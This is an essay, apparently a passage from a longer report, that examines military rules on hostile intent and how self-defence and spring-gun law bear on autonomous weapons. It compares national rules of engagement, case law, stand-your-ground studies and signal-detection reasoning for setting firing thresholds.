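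Erica Gaston's *When Looks Could Kill* (2017) is the most detailed account of how these differences worked in practice. Gaston, an international lawyer, compared American, French, German and British forces in Afghanistan. She drew on military studies, the rules that were public, and more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers. Many of the Americans also described Iraq. Interviewees typically responded to the same five scenarios, four of which produced the clearest contrasts.

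| Situation | American troops | German troops after mid-2009 | French troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man seems about to shoot | Could fire first | Could fire first | More inclined to wait until fired upon |
| A gunman fires, then drops his weapon | Could fire back | About half thought they could | None thought they could |
| Somebody is digging, perhaps to plant a bomb | Could fire, given some reason to suspect a bomb | Could in theory, but were rarely sure enough | Generally would not, and would seek specific authority first |
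| Somebody watches troops and talks on a phone | Most thought they could, if the call was linked to an attack | Would not | Would not without specific authority |

British soldiers who served after 2007 answered the first two much as the French did. Some who had served earlier thought they could fire at the man with the phone.

The German case is the most informative because the same army changed its rules while operating in the same region. Until mid-2009, Germany officially held that it was not in an armed conflict, and its soldiers understood that they could shoot only if shot at. New rules that July let them act on hostile intent. A commander who served in both periods told Gaston that his men would at first have "absolutely waited" for an opponent to open fire, but later would not have had to. Fighting in northern Afghanistan was also getting worse over those months, so the rules were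 not the only change.

Gaston's later article, *Soldier Self-Defense Symposium*, reports estimates by American lawyers and commanders that an average American soldier in a forward position might invoke self-defence for 80 or even 100 per cent of the times they fired. These estimates are impressions from interviews, not counts. The Americans were more often in heavy fighting, and more often had electronic eavesdropping with live translation, so they could learn what the man on the phone was saying. Better information or greater danger, rather than a looser rule, may therefore explain some of their readiness to fire.

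Still, the rule left a lot to the judgment of the person applying it. In parts of Iraq early in the war, soldiers routinely shot people digging at night. "Just having a shovel was enough," one American commander said. Troops later learned that Iraqi farmers dig at night to avoid the heat. The written definition of hostile intent did not change, but a military lawyer guessed in 2012 that perhaps a third of his colleagues would once have thought a man digging by the road at night was hostile, and that none did any more.

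### Misread intent and harm to civilians

Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School presented the Harvard clinic's research in a 2016 briefing for PHAP, an association of humanitarian professionals. The clinic had conducted about 50 interviews, mostly with American soldiers and veterans, and concluded that mistaken judgments of hostile intent were a major cause of the civilian casualties American forces inflicted in Afghanistan and Iraq. The clinic could not say how many casualties these mistakes caused, because public reports do not list them separately. However, Pentagon analysts had named misidentification as the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

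The Harvard clinic faulted the rule for giving troops almost no criteria for recognising hostile intent, so they fall back on instinct. A Marine lawyer told the researchers, "You know it when you see it," and the senior lawyer to the Joint Chiefs said that hostile intent would look different to everybody. The clinic also faulted the definition of "imminent" for having no outer limit. One Army lawyer said that the definition, read literally, "almost goes to infinity".

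Gaston reached similar conclusions, but her first round of interviews, in 2012, was part of the Harvard project. Because the two studies are not independent, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. However, several of the military's own studies also point to similar conclusions.

### Why soldiers want a broad rule

In Afghanistan the enemy wore no uniform, and the deadliest weapon was a bomb buried in the road. An attacker might be driving a car with explosives in the boot or holding a phone that could set off a mine. Soldiers who had to wait for a hostile act might therefore be unable to respond before the explosion. A senior military lawyer told Gaston that in 2002 he would have looked only for a man with a rifle, but later anyone in bulky clothes might be a bomber.

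Opponents also learn the rules and exploit them. Taliban fighters would shoot and then drop their weapons, knowing that many NATO soldiers were not allowed to fire at an unarmed man. A British soldier said that narrow rules meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags".

Restraint can also get civilians killed when soldiers are there to protect them. A human rights investigator described French troops in the Central African Republic whose rules were so tight that armed gangs taunted the soldiers by throwing pieces of their victims' flesh. Neugroschel, an American Navy lawyer, argues more generally that states can restrict targeting so much that they put civilians in more danger.

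The lack of time to deliberate is a good reason for letting soldiers act before the first shot, but a poor one for saying that "imminent" need not mean "immediate", since a threat that is days away leaves time to ask a superior, watch for longer or attempt an arrest. The better argument for the extended definition is that the chance to act may come before the threat is immediate. Gaston heard of men carrying what looked like weapons across the Pakistani border at a known transfer point, with no troops nearby. Some American commanders might fire because they would not find these men again. That is a serious military reason to fire, but it is hard to see why doing so should count as self-defence rather than an ordinary attack on suspected fighters.

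### Does self-defence displace the rules on targeting?

The main legal criticism is that troops who describe an attack as self-defence may ask only whether they felt threatened and skip the other tests in the law of armed conflict. Under that law, soldiers may attack civilians only while those civilians take a direct part in hostilities, and they must take feasible precautions to check. The treaties on the conduct of fighting contain no separate rule on a soldier's self-defence. "Troops in contact" is the usual phrase for calling in an air strike to help soldiers under threat. One American lawyer said that once somebody uses it, "suddenly you stop speaking about proportionality in the classic sense".

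In *Soldier Self-Defense Symposium*, Gaston quotes Colonel Gary Corn, an American military lawyer, as writing that hostile act and hostile intent had become "buzzwords for justifying attacks against potential, not immediate, threats". Several of her interviewees described a short-lived practice of leaving out wire or other bomb-making material and shooting whoever picked it up. The American government also used the justification beyond patrols. In March 2016, American aircraft killed an estimated 150 alleged fighters at a training camp in Somalia, and the government justified the strike as defending partner troops against a planned attack.

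Defenders of the present arrangement usually reply that rules of engagement are only policy, and that the law of armed conflict still governs a shot whatever soldiers call it. They also say that the worst cases are misuses of the rule, not faults in it. Both replies have some merit, since the standing rules require soldiers to comply with the law of armed conflict. Gaston answers that after 17 years the misuse had become normal practice, and that a generation of soldiers knew nothing else. Investigators told her that a claim of self-defence often ended their inquiry into whether a shot had been lawful. If so, the targeting rules still apply, but often nobody checks whether soldiers obeyed them.

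Most critics would keep the right to shoot first. The Harvard clinic explicitly accepts it but proposes a narrower definition of "imminent", either the pre-2005 American one or NATO's. It also suggests borrowing from the Pentagon's rules for domestic operations, under which a person may be an imminent threat if they have the capability to kill or seriously injure and demonstrate the intent to do so. More realistic training and permanent written guidance would help troops apply the test. Gaston also wants an outer limit on imminence, but she would give European soldiers more freedom than their criminal law allows and make it harder for commanders to withdraw those soldiers' power to act on hostile intent.

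### A car approaching a checkpoint

Suppose a car is 150 metres from a checkpoint, approaching at 60 kilometres an hour and not slowing down. It will arrive in nine seconds. The soldiers have learned a sequence known as the five Ss: shout or signal, shock the driver with a harmless laser or spotlight, show a weapon, take a split-second look to reassess, and shoot.

Under a strict hostile-act rule, soldiers at a checkpoint may fire on an approaching car only once it rams the barrier or somebody shoots from it. A woman in labour being rushed to hospital would probably survive, but a suicide bomber's first hostile act would be the explosion. An army could accept this rule only if it built checkpoints where a bomb could go off without killing the guards.

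Under a hostile-intent rule, the soldiers may fire at 50 metres if they conclude that the driver means to attack. They stop the bomber, but they also shoot at the woman's car. A commander at NATO's headquarters in Kabul told Gaston about a real case in which a soldier had followed the rules and shot at a car that was speeding because of a pregnancy. The Afghans had done nothing wrong.

Ignoring a warning is weaker evidence of hostile intent than it seems to soldiers at a checkpoint, because a driver may not notice the warning, understand it or be able to stop. Drivers in real incidents had bad brakes, loud radios, no glasses or no idea what a checkpoint was. One officer estimated that nine times out of ten, the people who came close enough to trigger the procedure weren't paying attention. An Army lawyer took a different view, telling the Harvard clinic that a driver who keeps going after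 a warning shot has seen it, knows the rules and is breaking them on purpose.

Militaries sometimes avoid the problem of judging intent by classifying threatening behaviour as a hostile act. An American training example does this for a vehicle "purposefully speeding directly at you", and some European guidance does the same for a speeding vehicle that ignores warning signs. This makes the condition for firing look observable, although the word "purposefully" still requires soldiers to judge the driver's intention.

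The proposed reforms would do little to protect this driver. Any car can carry a bomb, so every car would meet a capability test, and a car 50 metres away is three seconds from the soldiers, which fits any definition of "instant". A narrower definition would better protect the man digging or the man on the phone. Drivers at checkpoints would benefit more from clearer signs, earlier warnings and barriers that slow cars down.

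### Which signs of intent could a machine observe?

A sensor at the checkpoint could measure the car's speed and distance and detect whether it braked after the laser came on, probably more consistently than a tired soldier. A machine could also pick up a muzzle flash, a person crossing a perimeter or, with good enough images, a rifle turning towards a patrol. The national rules differ least on these signs.

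Recognising an object can be hard. In Iraq in 2007, an American helicopter crew mistook photographic equipment for rifles and a rocket launcher, and killed two Reuters cameramen and ten other civilians. Better cameras and software might reduce mistakes like this, because they concern something visible.

Other signs mean little without knowledge of the place. A drone's camera can show a man digging beside a road at two in the morning, but not whether people in that district irrigate their fields at night. Designers could supply that fact if they knew it, but American troops took years to learn it. Soldiers told Gaston that the right interpretation of a sign could change from one day to the next. A man on a phone in central Kabul was probably calling home, but if he was above a road where spotters directed mortar fire, he might be a spotter. Software might be good at detecting that his calls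 coincided with lulls in the shooting, but a person would still have to decide how strong that pattern must be to justify killing him.

Some apparently hostile behaviour is a reaction to the soldiers. When troops break into a house at night, the people inside run, shout or switch on a light. Soldiers have treated running away as tactical manoeuvring. A machine trained on records of past raids could learn the same mistake if the people who ran were all recorded as hostile.

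The American definition is therefore difficult to delegate to a machine. It requires assessing all known facts and circumstances, and its drafters doubted that any list of criteria would be enough. A designer who gives a machine a fixed list applies a different rule, which may be narrower or broader depending on the list. The unclassified section on self-defence, now more than twenty years old, does not mention autonomous weapons.

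### Changes since 2025

Political pressure in Washington has favoured looser rules, but the published definitions have not changed. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed that he had lifted restrictions on air strikes and raids, which widened the range of people American forces may target, according to The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes*. That directive concerned offensive operations. In September he told generals and admirals that the military would not fight with "stupid rules of engagement", and he repeated the phrase on 2 March 2026 when discussing the operation against Iran.

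Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) responded to Hegseth's remarks the same day, saying he had already weakened the posts and procedures meant to keep American forces within the laws of war. *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), published three days later, still named the 2005 document as the basic reference on hostile act and hostile intent. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) reported that in June Admiral Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, sent his subordinates a memo reminding them of their duty to protect civilians. His spokesman called it a general reminder.

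The most concrete change concerns drones over military bases in the United States, which commanders could previously engage only inside the fence line. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in January that guidance Hegseth signed in December 2025 removes that limit without stating a new distance, and classes unauthorised surveillance of a designated facility as a threat. A commander no longer has to infer that the drone is about to attack. Radar can establish that a drone is hovering near the base, but not whether its operator is spying for a foreign army or filming a nearby house.

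## What does the law ask of people, and of unattended devices, that use defensive force?

A soldier who shoots under the rules of engagement can still face a criminal court, and a European government can face a human rights court for what its soldiers did. Courts have long dealt with defenders who were wrong about the threat, and for about two centuries they have also dealt with guns that fire unattended. They have generally forgiven people who made mistakes and held the owners of devices responsible.

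### Sincere mistakes and reasonable ones

England has the more generous rule for people. In its leading case, *Williams (Gladstone)* (1983), a man called Mason saw a youth rob a woman, caught him and knocked him down. Gladstone Williams saw only the struggle, from a bus, and thought Mason was assaulting the youth. He got off and challenged Mason, who falsely claimed to be a police officer but could not produce a warrant card. Williams then punched him. The trial judge told the jury that the mistake could excuse Williams only if he had reasonable grounds for it. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It held that the unreasonableness of a belief might make a jury doubt that the defendant held it, but that if he did, the unreasonableness was "neither here nor there".

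Four years later the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Jamaica, applied this rule in *Beckford*, where a police officer had been convicted of murder for shooting a man he said he had thought was armed. The judges added that a person about to be attacked need not wait for the first blow or shot, so the rule covers something close to hostile intent as well as a hostile act. Parliament put the honest-belief rule into a statute in 2008. The rule does not cover mistakes defendants made because they were drunk, and the amount of force must be reasonable in the situation as they believed it to be.

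The English judges reached this rule through the definition of the crime. An assault requires an intention to use *unlawful* force, or recklessness about it, and somebody who thinks he is stopping a beating has neither. This argument helps decide who deserves punishment, but it is little help in deciding who should pay for the harm. In *Ashley* (2008), a civil claim over an unarmed man whom police shot during a raid, the House of Lords required the officer's belief to be reasonable as well as honest. The argument is even less use to the owner of an automatic gun, because the gun has no intention for a court to examine.

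Most American states require a reasonable belief in criminal cases too. Under the typical rule in the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #66* (2020), the defender's belief may be mistaken but must be objectively reasonable. New York's highest court explained why in 1986, in the case of Bernhard Goetz, who had shot four young men on the subway after one asked him for five dollars. The court reasoned that if a sincere belief were enough, citizens could set their own standards for using force.

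The American test allows for some of the defender's circumstances. According to the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission, jurors may consider that the defender was blind or had just been hit, but not that he was hot-tempered. They may also accept that someone in the heat of an attack can reasonably believe what "seems unreasonable to a calm mind". Engineers who choose a weapon's firing criteria have no claim to that allowance, because they decide calmly and with plenty of time.

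The Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962, takes a middle course. *Model Penal Code section 3.04* justifies force when the defender "believes" it is immediately necessary, and does not require that belief to be reasonable. A later section removes the defence for crimes of recklessness or negligence if the defender was reckless or negligent in forming the belief. If a man kills because of a careless mistake, a jury can therefore convict him of negligent homicide but not murder. This seems a sensible way to grade blame, and it could also apply to the people who test and deploy a weapon.

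All these rules protect human defenders. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, imagine a delivery robot that quietly follows a tired pedestrian home at night and then speeds up to overtake. They think the pedestrian might be justified in smashing it, even though it was harmless. American law makes no such allowance for a robot that mistakes the pedestrian for a threat, because the robot is property and has no right to preserve itself.

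### What the European Court asked of planners

In March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish republican armed group. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three had planted a car bomb, could set it off by radio, and would probably do so if challenged. The soldiers saw the suspects make sudden movements and opened fire at close range. None of the three was armed or carrying a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car. Police later found the explosives in Spain.

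Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to kill in defence of others only when the force is "absolutely necessary". In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights found that the soldiers themselves had not breached Article 2, because they had honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot to prevent an explosion. The court thought that demanding more would put an unrealistic burden on people who enforce the law, and might lead to their deaths or other people's.

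The judges nevertheless found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated Article 2 because of the way officials had planned and controlled the operation. The authorities had let the suspects into Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border. They had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong, and they had passed working hypotheses to the soldiers as though they were facts. The soldiers were trained to keep firing until a suspect was dead, so an error by the planners was likely to kill somebody. The dissenting judges thought the majority was relying on hindsight, and that arresting the suspects at the border might have left too little evidence to hold them.

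The majority's reasoning suits autonomous weapons well. A machine acts on what its designers and sensors supply, and it has even less chance than the soldiers had of detecting an error in that information. So it makes sense to ask whether the people who prepared it allowed for their own errors, and Deeks would ask much the same of State A's engineers. British law later divided responsibility in a similar way. In July 2005 police in London killed Jean Charles de Menezes, an electrician they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. Prosecutors charged no individual officer, but in 2007 a jury convicted the police force of a health and safety offence for how it ran the operation.

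Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, draws a stricter conclusion from human rights law. She argues that the state must decide individually whether to use force against each person, and that outside the conduct of hostilities people must be "continuously and actively (personally) engaged" every time a weapon applies force. That leaves very little room for autonomous weapons in policing, but more in war, where the law of armed conflict lets forces target whole categories, such as enemy soldiers.

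If Brehm is right, a sentry gun that fires on its own at a peacetime border is unlawful however accurate it is. *McCann* doesn't establish this, since people fired the shots in Gibraltar and the judges had no reason to consider a machine. Brehm's argument is also much weaker for a gun that shoots only at rockets, because a rocket carries nobody whose case needs individual consideration.

### Guns that fire with nobody there

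A spring gun is a firearm rigged to go off when somebody opens a door or walks into a wire. English landowners once set them in their woods. In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), the judges refused damages to a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in the wood and stepped on a wire by accident. *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (Bohlen and Burns, 1926) describes the strong protests that followed. In 1827, Parliament made it a crime to set a spring gun with intent to kill or seriously injure, except inside a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise.

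The best-known American case is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that intruders had been breaking into for ten years. They boarded it up, posted "no trespass" signs, and then tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from its trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height but lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. Marvin Katko, who was looking for old bottles and fruit jars to steal, opened the door, and the shot destroyed much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the court upheld the verdict. Under the ruling, an owner may not use a device to do what he could not lawfully do in person, such as maiming someone to stop a petty theft.

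*The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) looks to *Katko* for guidance on machines that guard property. The Brineys' spring gun shot a real thief, so the case did not involve a false alarm. The Brineys lost because the response was too severe for the threat, and they would also have lost if Edward Briney had been in the room and fired the gun himself.

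Three years later, the Supreme Court of California decided *People v. Ceballos* (1974). Don Ceballos had found pry marks on his garage door, so he wired a pistol to it. Two unarmed boys came back while he was out, and the gun shot one of them, aged 16, in the face. Ceballos argued that he could lawfully have shot a burglar himself, so he could lawfully set a pistol to do it. The judges unanimously upheld his conviction for assault with a deadly weapon. They wrote that a person who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, whereas deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion" and endanger children, firefighters and police officers. In Virginia, a spring gun in a shoe repair shop had already killed a policeman who was checking the door.

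### Why the owner answers for the actual facts

American courts had long accepted part of Ceballos's argument. An owner generally escaped liability if the device hit somebody whom he could lawfully have shot in person. That rule didn't settle the case of an intruder who looked dangerous but wasn't. A householder who was present could plead a reasonable mistake, but under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American civil law, the owner of a deadly device cannot. Its actual-facts standard, in a passage that the Supreme Court of California quoted, relieves the owner only if the intruder "is, in fact," dangerous or committing certain serious crimes.

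An owner is not liable if a watchman he hires makes a reasonable mistake, but he is liable if a spring gun he has set shoots someone in the same circumstances. Bohlen and Burns admit that this difference looks odd at first. They find the reason for it in *State v. Green* (1921), a South Carolina case in which a spring gun killed a trespasser in an empty house. A defender who pleads mistake must show that the circumstances would have convinced a reasonable person and that they convinced him. The second requirement protects harmless people because somebody who is present may see through misleading circumstances, and nobody is there to do so when a spring gun fires.

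Suppose, to use invented numbers, that over the years a hundred harmless people enter houses in ways that would look like burglary to any reasonable person. If the householders were at home with guns, perhaps thirty of the hundred would survive because somebody recognised a voice or hesitated. The law would excuse the householders who shot the other seventy. Spring guns would shoot all hundred. If a court excused the guns' owners whenever a reasonable person might have been fooled, it would excuse thirty deaths that a person would have prevented, and it could never tell which thirty. Holding the owners responsible for all hundred is harsh in the seventy cases where a householder would also have fired, but the owners chose not to have a person there who might have noticed the mistake.

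There is a fair case for allowing spring guns when people are at home. *§ 20.04 Spring Guns*, a textbook's account of the debate, notes that a device can stop an intruder before any confrontation, which may matter a lot to somebody old or ill. Bohlen and Burns thought one could argue for leniency towards a gun set at night in an occupied house, where an intruder is very unlikely to be harmless. They compared shooting a harmless intruder by mistake to a careful shot at a real attacker that hits a passer-by, for which the law would not hold the defender liable. But they found no decision supporting the distinction, and they expected courts to reject it.

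The Supreme Court of California had a different objection to the actual-facts rule. Quoting a commentary on the Model Penal Code, it said that under the rule "liability depends upon fortuitous results". An owner who fixed a pistol to a door would be innocent if it shot a murderer and guilty if it shot a firefighter, despite having behaved identically in both cases. The court therefore refused to let owners use the rule as a defence to a criminal charge, but did not change it for civil cases.

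A legislature can avoid this dependence on luck by judging the owner's decision to set the device. England's 1827 Act did so by making it a crime to set the gun, whether or not it hurt anybody. Texas gives people unusually broad powers to shoot to protect property, but does not let them delegate those powers to a device. Under the Texas Penal Code's *§ 9.41. Protection of One's Own Property* (2013) and the sections after it, a person may sometimes shoot a thief at night to protect belongings. A protective device may not be designed to kill or seriously injure, and the owner may not use one that he knows creates a substantial risk of doing so. Its use must also be reasonable in the circumstances as the owner reasonably believes them to be "when he installs the device". The Texas Penal Code's *Section 9.44. Use of Device to Protect Property* (2025) still contains the ban on deadly devices.

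The *Pennsylvania Suggested Standard Criminal Jury Instructions* list further grounds on which the defence can fail, including that people do not customarily use such a device for the purpose. Custom and warning matter because they let people keep away. Bohlen and Burns use the same reasoning to defend barbed wire. It may hurt a harmless trespasser slightly more than the owner could lawfully hurt him by hand, but the injury is minor, the wire is usually visible, and nobody can patrol a long boundary in person. On this view an owner has much more freedom to use a device that scratches than one that kills, which suggests looser licensing for systems that only jam or block.

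### Is an autonomous weapon a spring gun?

A spring gun detects only that something has moved its wire. Bohlen and Burns complained that such devices cannot tell a lawful visitor from an intruder, choose how much force to use, or give a warning. Some modern weapons can partly do these things. The Super aEgis II sentry gun can challenge a person before firing, and Phalanx ignores a ship sailing past at twenty knots. If a machine really can do all three, there is less reason to treat its owner more harshly than a person who uses force by mistake.

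*Green* suggests testing a machine by how many of its false alarms a person in its place would have caught. In the invented example, people spared thirty of the hundred harmless visitors. If a sensor-guided gun spared forty, its owner could argue that removing the person had caused no extra deaths. With a missile twelve seconds away, a person would probably add little, but a guard watching somebody walk towards a fence has time to look again and might notice that the intruder is a child or a lost farmer. The spring-gun analogy is therefore stronger for sentry guns than for ships' guns, even though the sentry gun may have better cameras.

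A device's ability to discriminate helps only if it distinguishes threats from harmless targets. For the people in a business jet that meets Phalanx's criteria, the gun works very much like one triggered by a wire across a doorway, because it can fire at them even though they pose no threat.

People could also make spring guns crudely selective by choosing where and when to set them. Almost anybody who breaks into a locked house at three in the morning is a burglar, but people walk through a wood for many reasons. The 1827 Act's exception allowed the guns only where a high proportion of the people likely to trigger them were real intruders. The limits on when and where C-RAM, an autonomous weapon, may fire work in much the same way.

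The analogy fails in an important respect, because *Katko* and *Ceballos* concerned property in unoccupied buildings. This was decisive in *Ceballos*, since a burglar in an empty garage threatened nobody's life. A destroyer has a crew of about 300, so failing to stop a real attack can kill more people than most false alarms. A weapon's crew can also watch it and switch it off, which the Brineys could not do from their home several miles from the farmhouse.

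Spring-gun law therefore supports making a state pay when its weapon hits a harmless target better than it supports banning the weapon. The reasoning in *Green* is about who should bear the risk when no person is there to notice a mistake. The bans on setting deadly devices rest largely on the low value of what the devices protected, and that reason does not apply to a gun that protects a crew.

### What happened when American states broadened self-defence

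Many American states traditionally required people outside their homes to retreat, if they safely could, before using deadly force. A growing majority of states no longer require this, according to the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission. Florida's "stand your ground" law of 2005 started the main wave of changes. It removed the duty to retreat, presumed that people who shot somebody breaking into their home had reasonably feared for their lives, and gave lawful defenders immunity from prosecution and civil claims. Defenders in public places still needed a reasonable belief. These laws therefore provide evidence about weakening the last-resort requirement, but not about replacing reasonable belief with honest belief.

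In a 2013 study, the economists Cheng and Hoekstra tested whether broader self-defence laws deterred crime, as supporters had hoped, by making criminals more afraid of armed victims. Between 2000 and 2010, 21 states broadened their laws. The economists compared the change in crime in those states with the change in states that had not (a difference-in-differences analysis). They found no evidence that the laws deterred burglary, robbery or aggravated assault. Murders and non-negligent manslaughters rose by about 8 per cent, or roughly 600 more deaths a year across those 21 states.

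Humphreys, Gasparrini and Wiebe (2017) looked only at Florida, using monthly deaths from 1999 to 2014. They estimated the trend before the law, measured how far later deaths departed from it, and compared Florida with New York, New Jersey, Ohio and Virginia. Homicides rose by 24 per cent and firearm homicides by 32 per cent. Suicides, which a self-defence law should not affect, did not change. This makes it less likely that a general change in Florida, such as easier access to guns, explains the result.

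Florida was an extreme case. Degli Esposti and colleagues (2022) applied a similar method to 41 states from 1999 to 2017, 23 of which had adopted such laws. On average, homicides rose by 7.8 per cent and firearm homicides by 8.0 per cent. The largest increases, of 16 to 34 per cent, were mostly in southern states such as Alabama and Florida, and several other states showed no clear change. *The Science of Gun Policy*, a 2024 review by the research organisation RAND, rates the evidence that these laws increase firearm homicides as "supportive", its highest rating.

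The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because states did not adopt their laws at random, and Florida's housing market collapsed soon after its law took effect. The finding that killings increased is still fairly strong, because it holds across different methods and data. The evidence against deterrence is harder to generalize, since it covers a few crimes in one country, but it gives no reason to assume that a broader right to shoot will scare attackers off.

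None of these studies counted mistaken killings. A death certificate can record a homicide without showing whether the dead person was attacking anyone. The additional deaths could include real attackers, people killed in arguments that neither side walked away from, and harmless people mistaken for threats. Cheng and Hoekstra could not entirely rule out that police had recorded some justified killings as crimes, although a follow-up by Humphreys and colleagues found that unlawful homicides in Florida had also risen. Laboratory studies of shooting decisions measure mistakes much more directly.

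It would be wrong to apply the 8 per cent to machines. The laws worked by changing the behaviour of people who heard about them, who perhaps carried a gun more often or stayed in a quarrel they would otherwise have left. A new law does not change the sensitivity of a Phalanx gun, and governments that fire missiles at warships weigh risks differently from burglars. The people who choose a weapon's settings might still demand less evidence if they expected courts to excuse false alarms, but studies of armed citizens cannot show how large that effect would be.

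## How does the threshold for firing set the number of mistakes?

Whoever chooses a weapon's firing criteria also decides, roughly, how many harmless contacts it will hit and how many attackers it will let through. *Signal detection theory*, which engineers and psychologists use to study how people and instruments distinguish signals from noise, explains why these two numbers are linked.

Suppose a ship's computer gives every contact a threat score. Harmless contacts average 40 and attackers 60, but scores vary within both groups, so a lost pilot flying low and fast might score 62 and a slow missile 48. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, separate two influences on the result: *sensitivity*, which depends on how little the groups overlap, and *bias*, which depends on where the decision maker puts the threshold.

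If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, a threshold of 50 produces false alarms for about 16 per cent of harmless contacts and misses about 16 per cent of attackers. Raising the threshold to 60 cuts false alarms to about 2 per cent, but half the attackers get through. Lowering it to 40 does the reverse. Reducing both errors requires better evidence. If a new sensor moved the averages apart to 30 and 70, both error rates would fall to about 2 per cent at a threshold of 50.

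People tend to move their thresholds without meaning to. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024) put 79 American soldiers in a virtual town and had them shoot figures in enemy camouflage and let friendly ones pass. On some trials, the two patterns were blended to make them harder to tell apart. In sessions where the only penalty for a mistake was a vibration from a belt, the soldiers shot 11 per cent of friendly figures with clear patterns and 29 per cent with blended ones. Blending also raised the share of enemies they shot from 64 to 81 per cent, so a good part of the change came from a greater readiness to shoot. In sessions where the penalty was an electric shock, blending raised the share of friendly figures shot by a similar amount but slightly lowered the share of enemies shot. Each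 soldier made only about 15 of these decisions per session, and nobody's life depended on them, so the exact percentages may not hold on a real patrol. A machine with a fixed threshold would still make more mistakes when the picture was poor, but it would not become readier to shoot.

### What each mistake costs

The best place for the threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that a contact is a real threat, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Firing costs *F* if the contact is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Holding fire costs *M* if the threat is real, so its expected cost is pM. Firing is the better choice when

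(1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to p > F/(F + M).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, it is 90 per cent. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

For decades, medicine has had the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that doctors have not used it widely because its thresholds seem implausibly far from the ones they act on. In their account, the benefit of a treatment is the difference it makes to a sick patient, so *M* should be the harm that firing would prevent. If the gun stops only half the missiles it fires at, *M* is half the expected damage. The rule also assumes that no further test is available. A captain with three minutes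 to spare can send a warning or launch a helicopter to look, and should usually do so before comparing *p* with the threshold.

Suppose that firing at a real missile saves 30 sailors on average, and that a navy considers losing an uncrewed boat about as bad as losing one life. Measured in lives, the thresholds are as follows.

| What the contact is, if harmless | Destroyer (M = 30) | Boat with no crew (M = 1) |
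|---|---|---|
| A stray drone (F = 0.1) | 0.3% | 9% |
| A business jet with four aboard (F = 4) | 12% | 80% |
| An airliner with 300 aboard (F = 300) | 91% | 99.7% |

The crew will not know which row applies, so *F* has to be an average over the harmless things the contact might be. If one in ten harmless contacts on that course is an airliner and the rest are stray drones, *F* is about 30, mostly because of the airliners, and the destroyer's threshold is 50 per cent.

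Lives aboard the target are only part of *F* if a mistaken shot could start a war. Leys describes the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American warships were dropping practice depth charges to make it surface, and the Russian sailors thought the Americans were trying to kill them. The submarine carried nuclear torpedoes and could launch them without asking Moscow. Its second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, did not think the ships were attacking and refused his consent. The formula gives a threshold very close to 100 per cent here, because a false alarm could have started a nuclear war, while a miss would have lost one submarine.

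The 12 per cent in the table is harder to accept, because it means the destroyer should fire at a contact that is probably a business jet. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, explains that it can be best to act as if the less likely possibility were true, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. But killing the people in a jet is far worse than annoying a bank customer. The 12 per cent figure also fits badly with the reasonable-belief and honest-belief standards, because an officer who thinks the contact is probably harmless believes only that it might be a threat.

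One could argue that killing a bystander is worse than failing to save a sailor. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a weight for patients who mind the harm of a treatment more than the harm of the disease, and a navy could do the same. If it counted each bystander's death five times, the threshold for the business jet would rise from 12 to 40 per cent. The weight would have to reach 7.5 for the threshold to reach 50 per cent. Arithmetic cannot determine what the weight should be. But any firing threshold implies a ratio between the harms of the two mistakes, even if nobody has discussed it, and working out that ratio is a good way to find out whether the people responsible would defend it.

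### Why most alarms can be false

When attackers are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it catches 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless contacts. Suppose it meets 10,000 contacts, of which 10 are hostile. It will flag about 10 attackers and about 100 harmless contacts, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are real. The table compares this setting with a stricter one, both in quiet waters and in a war. The stricter setting catches 90 per cent of attackers and flags 0.1 per cent of harmless contacts.

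| Hostile contacts in 10,000 | Setting | Attackers flagged | Attackers missed | Harmless contacts flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Looser | 9.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | Stricter | 9 | 1 | 10 | 47% |
| 2,000 | Looser | 1,980 | 20 | 80 | 96% |
| 2,000 | Stricter | 1,800 | 200 | 8 | 99.6% |

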